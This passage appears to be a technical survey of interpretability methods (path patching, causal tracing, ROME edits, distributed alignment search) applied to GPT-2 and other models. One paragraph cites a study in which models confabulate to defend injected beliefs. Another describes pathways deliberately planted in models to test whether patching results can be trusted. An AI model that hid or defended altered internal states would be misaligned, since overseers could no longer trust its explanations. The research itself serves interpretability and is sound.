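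Wang and colleagues also wanted to know which earlier heads control the weights. For this they introduced path patching, which changes what one head passes to another and leaves the first head's other effects alone. They store all activations on both prompts. Then they run the critical prompt with one head, the sender, set to its control activation and all other heads frozen at their critical activations, and record what arrives at the receiver, for example at the queries of the name movers. In a final run on the critical prompt, they overwrite only these queries and let everything after them respond normally. (They don't freeze the MLPs, so the path from sender to receiver may pass through some of them.)

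In this way they found that the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. When they patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The duplicate token and induction heads act mainly on the values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads therefore copy the position of the first "John", which then determines where the name movers attend.

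A separate test, which doesn't use attention weights, showed that the name movers copy names. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's value and output matrices to it, and converted the result into scores for all tokens. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

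Attention patterns alone can therefore mislead. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment with the same kind of sentence. The researchers inserted activations from a version with a different indirect object, such as "Alice", and the name movers copied the substituted content as usual. An analysis that only identified the active heads would have found a circuit working normally.

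### What each control prompt holds fixed

Experimenters can change the names in the example sentence in several ways:

| Control prompt | Right answer | Name that repeats | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Tom and Anna …, Kate gave | none | none | – |
| When Mary and John …, Kate gave | none | none | – |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | Mary | first |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Mary | John | first |
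| When Tom and Anna …, Anna gave | Tom | Anna | second |

In the critical prompt, the answer is "Mary", and the name that repeats is "John", which first appears in second place.

For path patching and ablation, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, as in the first row. They ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages over such sentences. Averages over ordinary task sentences would have preserved anything those sentences have in common, including the repetition of one name. Using three unrelated names removes that repetition but keeps the grammar and the expectation of a name.

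This contrast shows that the S-inhibition heads matter, but not what they signal. They might tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the second name whatever it is. To find out, Wang and colleagues varied the two signals independently. They patched the S-inhibition heads' output from six kinds of sentences into the original one and measured the logit difference:

| Repeated name | Same position | Reversed position |
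|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the repeated name stays the same and by 4.93 when it changes to the other name. The interaction is only −0.39, so the two effects are nearly additive and pure insertion is roughly correct here. Wang and colleagues could establish this only because they included the mixed prompts. The position signal also seems to be relative, since patching from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference practically unchanged.

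The choice of control prompt strongly affects which heads seem important. When Wang and colleagues patched in the duplicate token and induction heads' activations from sentences with the position reversed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the figure was below 8%. The heads seem essential with the first control but almost irrelevant with the second, because the position they signal is then the same in both prompts.

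If the two prompts differ only in the order of the first two names, patching the name movers should change little, because they copy "Mary" either way and their output is nearly the same on both prompts. If the prompts differ only in the second "John", whether it is changed to "Mary" or to "Kate", patching can't reveal the role of the previous token heads. These heads act at "went", which comes before the changed word, so their activations are identical in the two runs.

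Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a similar dependence when they ranked all 144 heads by how much replacing each one reduced the logit difference. When the control prompt used three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) ranked second. When the control prompt swapped the two original names instead, head 5.5 and the other three induction heads dropped out of the top 26. This is probably because swapping the names throughout gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the repeated name is still the second one mentioned.

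### Redundant and jointly necessary components

Even with a fixed pair of prompts, removing a component from the critical run and restoring it in the control run can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an AND gate, in which the model needs two components, A and B, and an OR gate, in which either is enough. If the logit difference is 0 on the control prompt and 4 on the critical prompt, the two tests give:

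| | Gain from restoring A alone | Loss from removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0 | 4 |
| OR gate | 4 | 0 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the loss from removing a component minus the gain from restoring it exactly equals the interaction between the component and the rest of the model, here +4 for the AND gate and −4 for the OR gate. They measured this interaction in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs, with three unrelated names as the control. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, and removing any of eleven other heads had a larger effect. The interaction is −2.28, so 9.9 behaves much like part of an OR gate.

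The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the reverse pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by the loss from removing them, but only 5.5 does by the gain from restoring them, at 19th. This is because restoring an induction head in the control run signals that the second name is a repetition, which makes the name movers attend to the first name. In the control prompt that name is "Tom", so copying it doesn't help the model predict "Mary".

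The gate model is too simple for some heads. The negative name movers also have a positive interaction, but they harm performance, and the harm depends on the S-inhibition heads. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, each negative name mover does about half as much harm. A head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify the other heads involved or what they do together.

The two directions agree better when the paired prompts are more similar. The rank correlation between gains and losses was 0.92 when the control prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations. This is an argument for minimal pairs, but the two directions agreed under the name swap partly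 because it hid the induction heads in both.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%, though they had expected the task to fail. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output, and selected eight backup name movers. Four of these attended to names and copied them much as the ablated heads had. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one tracked the subject. Both negative name movers now reduced the logit difference less than before, and one began to increase it.

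The 5% is therefore the net result of a large loss, more help from some heads and less harm from others. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that only some of the "backup" heads contribute more when the name movers are absent. Three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) contributed about as much with the name movers present as without them. The contribution of another head, 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

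The heads outside the circuit also change their role as a group. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads with their control activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference, and without it they reduce it by 1.08. (Wang and colleagues lost only 0.46 when they removed everything outside the circuit, but they used averages and also counted the tokens at which each head acts.)

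Later researchers called such compensation self-repair and found it in other models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that usually no backup switches on. Some components always work against another component, and deleting that other component also removes their opposition to it. Researchers can't distinguish this from a true backup with a single deletion, because it compares only two states of the component, present and absent.

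Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually, in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their activation on a statement and on its opposite. At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at 0 it lies halfway. If another component switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution E should stay flat and then jump. If it always opposes the signal in proportion, the points should lie on a line:

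E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

Suppose the component's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal model, the component lowers the score for the right verdict by 2. At λ = 0, where the signal is gone, it raises the score by 1. It seems to be compensating for the missing signal, although its rule hasn't changed.

Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, as it is for an opponent, and positive in 16. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were opponents.

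This is good evidence that many apparent backups are components that normally counteract a signal and stop doing so when it is removed. It doesn't cover all cases, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for weights that promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range. It also shows that "ablation" is a vague term. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, and the apparent amount of self-repair depends on the size of that change.

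### Missed causes

The philosophical difficulty behind these results is that patching and ablation count a component as a cause only if the output would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two well-known philosophical problems with this definition to neural networks.

One is overdetermination, which corresponds to an OR gate. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one rock would not have saved the bottle, so by the definition neither rock was a cause. In a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have mattered only if she had missed. Mueller puts the backup heads in this second category. Researchers can find them by deleting the components they already know and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did. With true overdetermination,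 researchers don't know which heads to delete first, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups.

The other problem is that causal dependence isn't transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but didn't survive because of the boulder. The same thing happens in the GPT-2 circuit. Reversing the order of "Mary" and "John" at the start of the sentence reverses the position signal, and reversing that signal alone makes the model rank "John" above "Mary". But the answer to the reversed sentence is still "Mary", because the names have moved too.

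Methods that keep only components with an effect on the final output may therefore miss how a model builds its intermediate results. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier analysis of numbered lists had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature as the target instead of the model's answer, and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

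Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even in a large network, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Effects in networks are a matter of degree, so a redundant component should still have a small one. But researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below some threshold, so they could still miss it.

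Mueller himself gives the best reply. As of 2024, nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and when several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable share. The work on self-repair partly supports this. Billy's rock does nothing unless Suzy misses, but a component that opposes another already has an effect in the intact model, in the opposite direction. Researchers can also measure how much a component interacts with the rest of the model without testing every combination. The large interaction of 9.9 is a reason to distrust the component's small loss, though it doesn't show which heads could replace that component.

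Another practical remedy, this one for non-transitivity, is to choose a nearer target, as in Mueller's reanalysis or in path patching to the queries of known heads. This requires a separate search for each target and yields a growing number of components of doubtful relevance. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues a sequence.

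### Fixing the pairs in advance

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits but often tested them on different prompts with different measures. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set common conditions for testing them on four tasks and four models, including GPT-2 small. The tasks are choosing between two names, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt comes with fixed control prompts, and each prompt in the names task has eight.

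The benchmark scores a method by keeping the part of the model that the method ranks as most important (the circuit) and replacing the rest with control activations. It measures how much of the logit difference remains, on the same scale as normalised recovery, for circuits of ten sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best.

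On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen connections score 0.75. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, scores 0.03 if it uses activations from the control prompts and 0.29 if it uses averages. Mueller and colleagues point out that the control prompts should give the better score, because the evaluation also uses them. A good score therefore means that a method has found the components that distinguish these particular prompts.

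A good score needn't mean that the method would find the true circuit. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the same task. Patching each connection without approximation scores an excellent 0.02 in GPT-2 small, but in the model with the known circuit it ranked the connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

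In the same year, other teams competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 on the names in GPT-2 small, which leaves little room for improvement. One of the methods that scored 0.02 did much worse in Qwen-2.5, a newer model, with a score of 0.57. The best method depended on the measure. In a second track, teams had to find where a model represents a specific variable, such as the position of the repeated name, but the only team to enter didn't attempt the names.

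Fixed prompt pairs can show whether one method beats another under the same conditions, but not whether those conditions isolate the computation of interest. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the control prompt largely defines the task. For finding circuits, they replace only the second mention of the subject with a new name, as in the second row of the table of control prompts. They note that when the alternative is a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over that name, which is different from simply producing the indirect object. This control also hides what the previous token heads do at "went".

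The benchmark calls this control "ABC", Wang and colleagues' label for three unrelated names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise replaces only one name and attributes the procedure to Wang and colleagues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead swaps the roles of the two names, which changes the right answer. These studies all use the same name for the task, but they find circuits by changing the prompt in different ways, so a disagreement between their circuits needn't mean that one is wrong.

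The choice of control prompt probably matters more for some tasks than for others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several kinds of control sequences for models that detect repeats in proteins. The resulting circuits differed more in size than in their core mechanism, and the smallest were largely contained in the others. Detecting a repeat may be a simpler contrast than choosing a name, where position, identity and repetition can all change separately. The benchmark's eight control prompts already vary most of these factors, so researchers could run the same method with several of them and report which heads appear each time.

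## Recalling a fact

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a language model needs a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where models store such facts, using a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They used the same sentence in the critical and control runs, but added random noise to its subject in the control run.

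### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, and 1,000 factual sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They added the noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors. They then restored the residual stream to its normal value, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

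On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, to 8.5%. Restoring a single state helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where a large effect is nearly automatic, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the gain peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15.

Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of the MLPs or only those of attention. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last token of the subject, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. In another test, they restored the stream in an early layer but held the later MLPs at that token to their noisy outputs. The gain disappeared, but it remained when they did the same with attention.

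They proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve the model's stored information about a subject once its full name has appeared, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some sentences didn't fit this pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

Later studies that use the same kind of noise mostly find the same pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models, some of which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the largest effects at the last subject token in GPT-J, two Qwen models and Llama 3. The layer with the largest effect is less stable. In GPT-J, the peak was in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule,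 but in layers 13–15 for instances of it.

### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the result depends on the noise. They collected 145 pairs of facts with interchangeable subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject with another real name. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

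This doesn't show that the noise result is wrong, because the two controls remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps the properties the two landmarks share, such as being famous buildings in European capitals. Noise removes these properties too, so there is more to restore. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

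But noise also introduces a confound. The noisy vectors don't correspond to any word in the model's training data, so its later layers may stop working normally. The difference between the runs then includes a difference in how the model processes its input, and a site that only restores normal processing looks like one that stores the fact.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the task of choosing between two names. On ordinary sentences, the name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58, and this pattern held when the second "John" was replaced with "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after the replacement (a normalised recovery of 1.04), but recovered only about half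 of it after noise (0.49). The noise evidently disturbed more than the information about which name repeats.

A broken control run can also inflate the recovery at every site. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the critical prompt, 0 on a sensible control prompt and 2 after patching, so that R = 0.5. If noise lowers the control value to −4 but the patched value is still 2, then R = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about its own experiments, in which noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. Its main findings held when neutral words replaced the noise, so noise doesn't always lead to wrong conclusions.

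Meng and colleagues had also varied the noise. When they matched it to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, for example, they still found the peak, although the effects were smaller. The exact amount of noise is therefore less of a concern, but a random vector with realistic statistics still doesn't correspond to a real word.

### Probability or logit difference

The choice of output measure affects which token seems important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

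| Control | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly has the largest effect on probability. It is only slightly ahead on logit difference when the control is another name, and it is behind when the control is noise.

Part of the reason may be that measuring effects in probability exaggerates the large ones. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, raising its logit by 2 brings it to about 7%, while raising it by 4 brings it to about 36%. Doubling the effect on the logit makes the gain in probability almost six times as large, so a site with a modestly larger effect than the others can look like a sharp peak.

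Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. In the names task, the replacement left the original answer with an average probability of 3%, so no component could lower that average by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability, but found both with the logit difference. They recommend using the logit difference and, wherever possible, real replacement words.

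Calculating a logit difference requires a rival answer, and adding noise doesn't produce one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the rival from a dataset. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the answer is "Virginia" and the rival is "Milan". A site that encoded only that the answer is an American state would raise this difference, but probably wouldn't if the rival were "Ohio".

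Restoring several layers at once sharpens the peak further. Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLPs together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring them all may keep noisy information from re-entering between them. In either case the effect belongs to the whole group, so a plot that assigns it to the middle layer makes the fact look more localised than it is.

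### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues had a second line of evidence. If the middle MLPs store facts, changing one of them should change a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), modifies the matrix W with which a single MLP writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + a bᵀ

For an MLP activation x, the edit adds (b · x) a to the layer's output. The vector b is chosen so that b · x is large for the subject and small for most other text, and the vector a is chosen so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. The edits worked, including on rephrased prompts.

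A successful edit at the traced location is weak evidence if edits work just as well elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using 652 facts that it knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

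(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where this model is usually edited, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the input that tracing uses.

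Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run of the model carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They still credit tracing with showing that the last subject token is important.

Another reading is that tracing doesn't identify the layer where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording a prompt can't move a fact within the model's weights, but it can change how the model retrieves the fact or which other cues point to Paris, and tracing picks up all of these changes. In *Moir* (2026), the tracing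 peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

Some researchers have stopped using tracing to choose a layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites the weak correlation and uses gradients instead. However, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. The two findings are compatible, because tracing may indicate a good region on average without predicting the best layer for a particular fact.

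### Patching along one direction

A third explanation for the mismatch came from research on smaller targets. An MLP's activation has thousands of numbers, and the feature of interest may correspond to one direction among them. Researchers can patch only that direction. If v has length 1, the patched activation is

patched = control + (v · critical − v · control) v

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

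Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x1 and x2. The first, x1, is 1 on the critical prompt and −1 on the control prompt, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, x2, affects the output but is 0 on both prompts. Patching both numbers from the critical prompt into the control run changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) but leaves the output the same.

Now patch only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The critical activation has a projection of 1/√2 on v and the control activation one of −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying this by v gives (1, 1), and the patched activation is

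(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has switched on x2, which changes the output. The diagonal combines two numbers. One differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The other, which they call dormant, can affect the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching either number alone has no effect, and neither prompt produces the state (0, 1).

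MLPs offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the average preference reversed:

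| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the part that nothing reads, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. (Every dimension of the stream has some later reader, so there they counted as disconnected whatever the name movers' queries ignore.)

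The same pattern appeared for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along a learned direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished after removing the disconnected part of the direction or when patching the whole MLP instead.

A ROME edit adds (b · x) a to the MLP's output, and a patch along v adds a similar product, a number times W v. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

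Makelov and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains.
- Patch the whole component and compare the effects.
- Check which part of the direction distinguishes the prompts. If the part that can affect the output hardly differs between them, it is dormant.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, since everything written earlier at that token has to pass through it.
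- Look beyond the final answer, for example at which earlier components write to the direction.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion". Activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that reflects this variation will have a disconnected part. They see this as a fact about how networks represent information, not a reason to reject an explanation.

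Wu and colleagues support this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the real pathway. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues get 1.8 when they patch with only the remainder, so the first check would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

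The counterexample works only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. If v must have length 1, as in the patching formula, the remainder also gives 5 and the direction passes the check. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they write that it would strengthen it. The check is still unreliable here, because after rescaling the supposedly illusory diagonal through the first two numbers passes too. With a single output number, only one direction affects the output, so the check can't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the axes exchanges the roles of the directions. An MLP that outputs 768 numbers is a more meaningful test.

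Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more practical. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several usually contribute. For facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model produce "Rome" and would probably not work for other landmarks. This criticism doesn't apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

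The strongest evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view is a control in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, with an even stronger effect, although random weights can't contain anything the model learned about names. A trained MLP might still contain two useful directions that normally cancel out, which the patch separates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to be common. The patch shows that a direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers specify which of the two they are claiming.

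### Learned directions in 2026

In the two-number example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1). If the output is x2, the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of patching both numbers. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first-order approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

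DAS is normally trained to produce a larger effect, so it tends to select such parts. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the model's last state changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They tested fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Inside the network, ordinary DAS even produced effects at sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

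They conclude that researchers should report the effect of patching the whole state next to that of any learned direction. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. The comparison takes little compute because it requires no training. But it can't rule out directions whose effects really do cancel out, since these would also produce a small total effect.

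In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four existing models so that they would know which patches relied on them. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on the hidden pathway for three of the four pathway types.

One common safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations beyond a certain distance. Liu and Chen found such measures unreliable. In the pronoun task, two of them did worse than chance because patches working through a hidden pathway often lay closer to normal activations than genuine patches did. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses did well in some settings and worse than chance in others.

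Looking at what happens after the patch worked better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This measure ranked patches that relied on one of the same three types of pathway above genuine patches 82 to 100% of the time. For the fourth type, which kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, the figure was 39 to 70% on the three larger models, where guessing would give 50%.

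In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement did so when Liu and Chen barred it from the direction it had found first and from the one to four directions in which activations vary most. This suggests that hidden pathways are rare in ordinary patching and more of a risk when an optimiser has to search for an alternative. But the same test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used the fourth type of planted pathway, so it is still unknown how often real models contain pathways of that type.

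## Redefined words and planned rhymes

A patch can also change a model's answer simply because it swaps part of the prompt. This is why recovery at the edited words of the Python programs was nearly automatic in the early layers. A few layers later, information about the original word has already reached other tokens, so patching that word no longer reproduces the other run exactly, though it can still come close.

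In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) show how the effect of restoring activations moves between tokens from layer to layer. They corrupted some of the numbers in sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and restored activations in a 10-layer transformer without MLPs. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted token affected the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an unchanged one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring the unchanged tokens had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the last token. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, though the depth of the changeover depended on the task.

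Two sets of experiments from 2026, one on redefined words and one on rhymes, show how hard it is to distinguish a computation from a swap of the input.

### When "doctor" means "forest"

Suppose a prompt reads "In this game, doctor means forest. Question: In this game, a word related to doctor is". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A similar conflict occurs in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and are slower if the word names a different colour.

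Researchers tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 176 such redefinitions, each in four formats. In the neutral prompts, a word with little meaning of its own, such as "thing" or "item", replaced "doctor" in both places. They measured interference as the amount by which the familiar word reduced the preference for the right answer:

interference = [log p(forest) − log p(hospital)] on the neutral prompt − [log p(forest) − log p(hospital)] on the conflict prompt

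All 11 models showed interference on average, from 1.31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. This means that the familiar word multiplied the odds of "hospital" against "forest" by about 4 to 15. The size of the effect depended on the kind of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Familiar rival | Mean interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | small means big | tiny | 1.16 |
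| Unrelated word | doctor means forest | hospital | 3.97 |
| Another sense or entity | jaguar means car | animal | 2.66 |
| Technical sense | port means socket | harbor | 2.54 |

In the Eiffel Tower pair, the right answer changed with the prompt, but here both prompts have the same right answer, "forest", and the same rival, "hospital". If a model is generally biased towards "hospital", perhaps because it is the more common word, that bias cancels out when the prompts are compared. Keeping the two words fixed controls for only part of the response, because the model may still output "forest" on one prompt and "hospital" on the other, in which case its last layers prepare different words.

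Besides its link to hospitals, "doctor" differs from "item" in having a strong meaning of its own, which might make any redefinition harder to apply. A prompt that defines "piano" as "forest", scored on the same two answers, would separate the two explanations. Some indirect evidence suggests that the link matters. For three of the four kinds, the more strongly a model preferred the familiar rival when the prompt contained no redefinition, the more interference it showed. The researchers found no such relationship for opposites.

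### Patching three words

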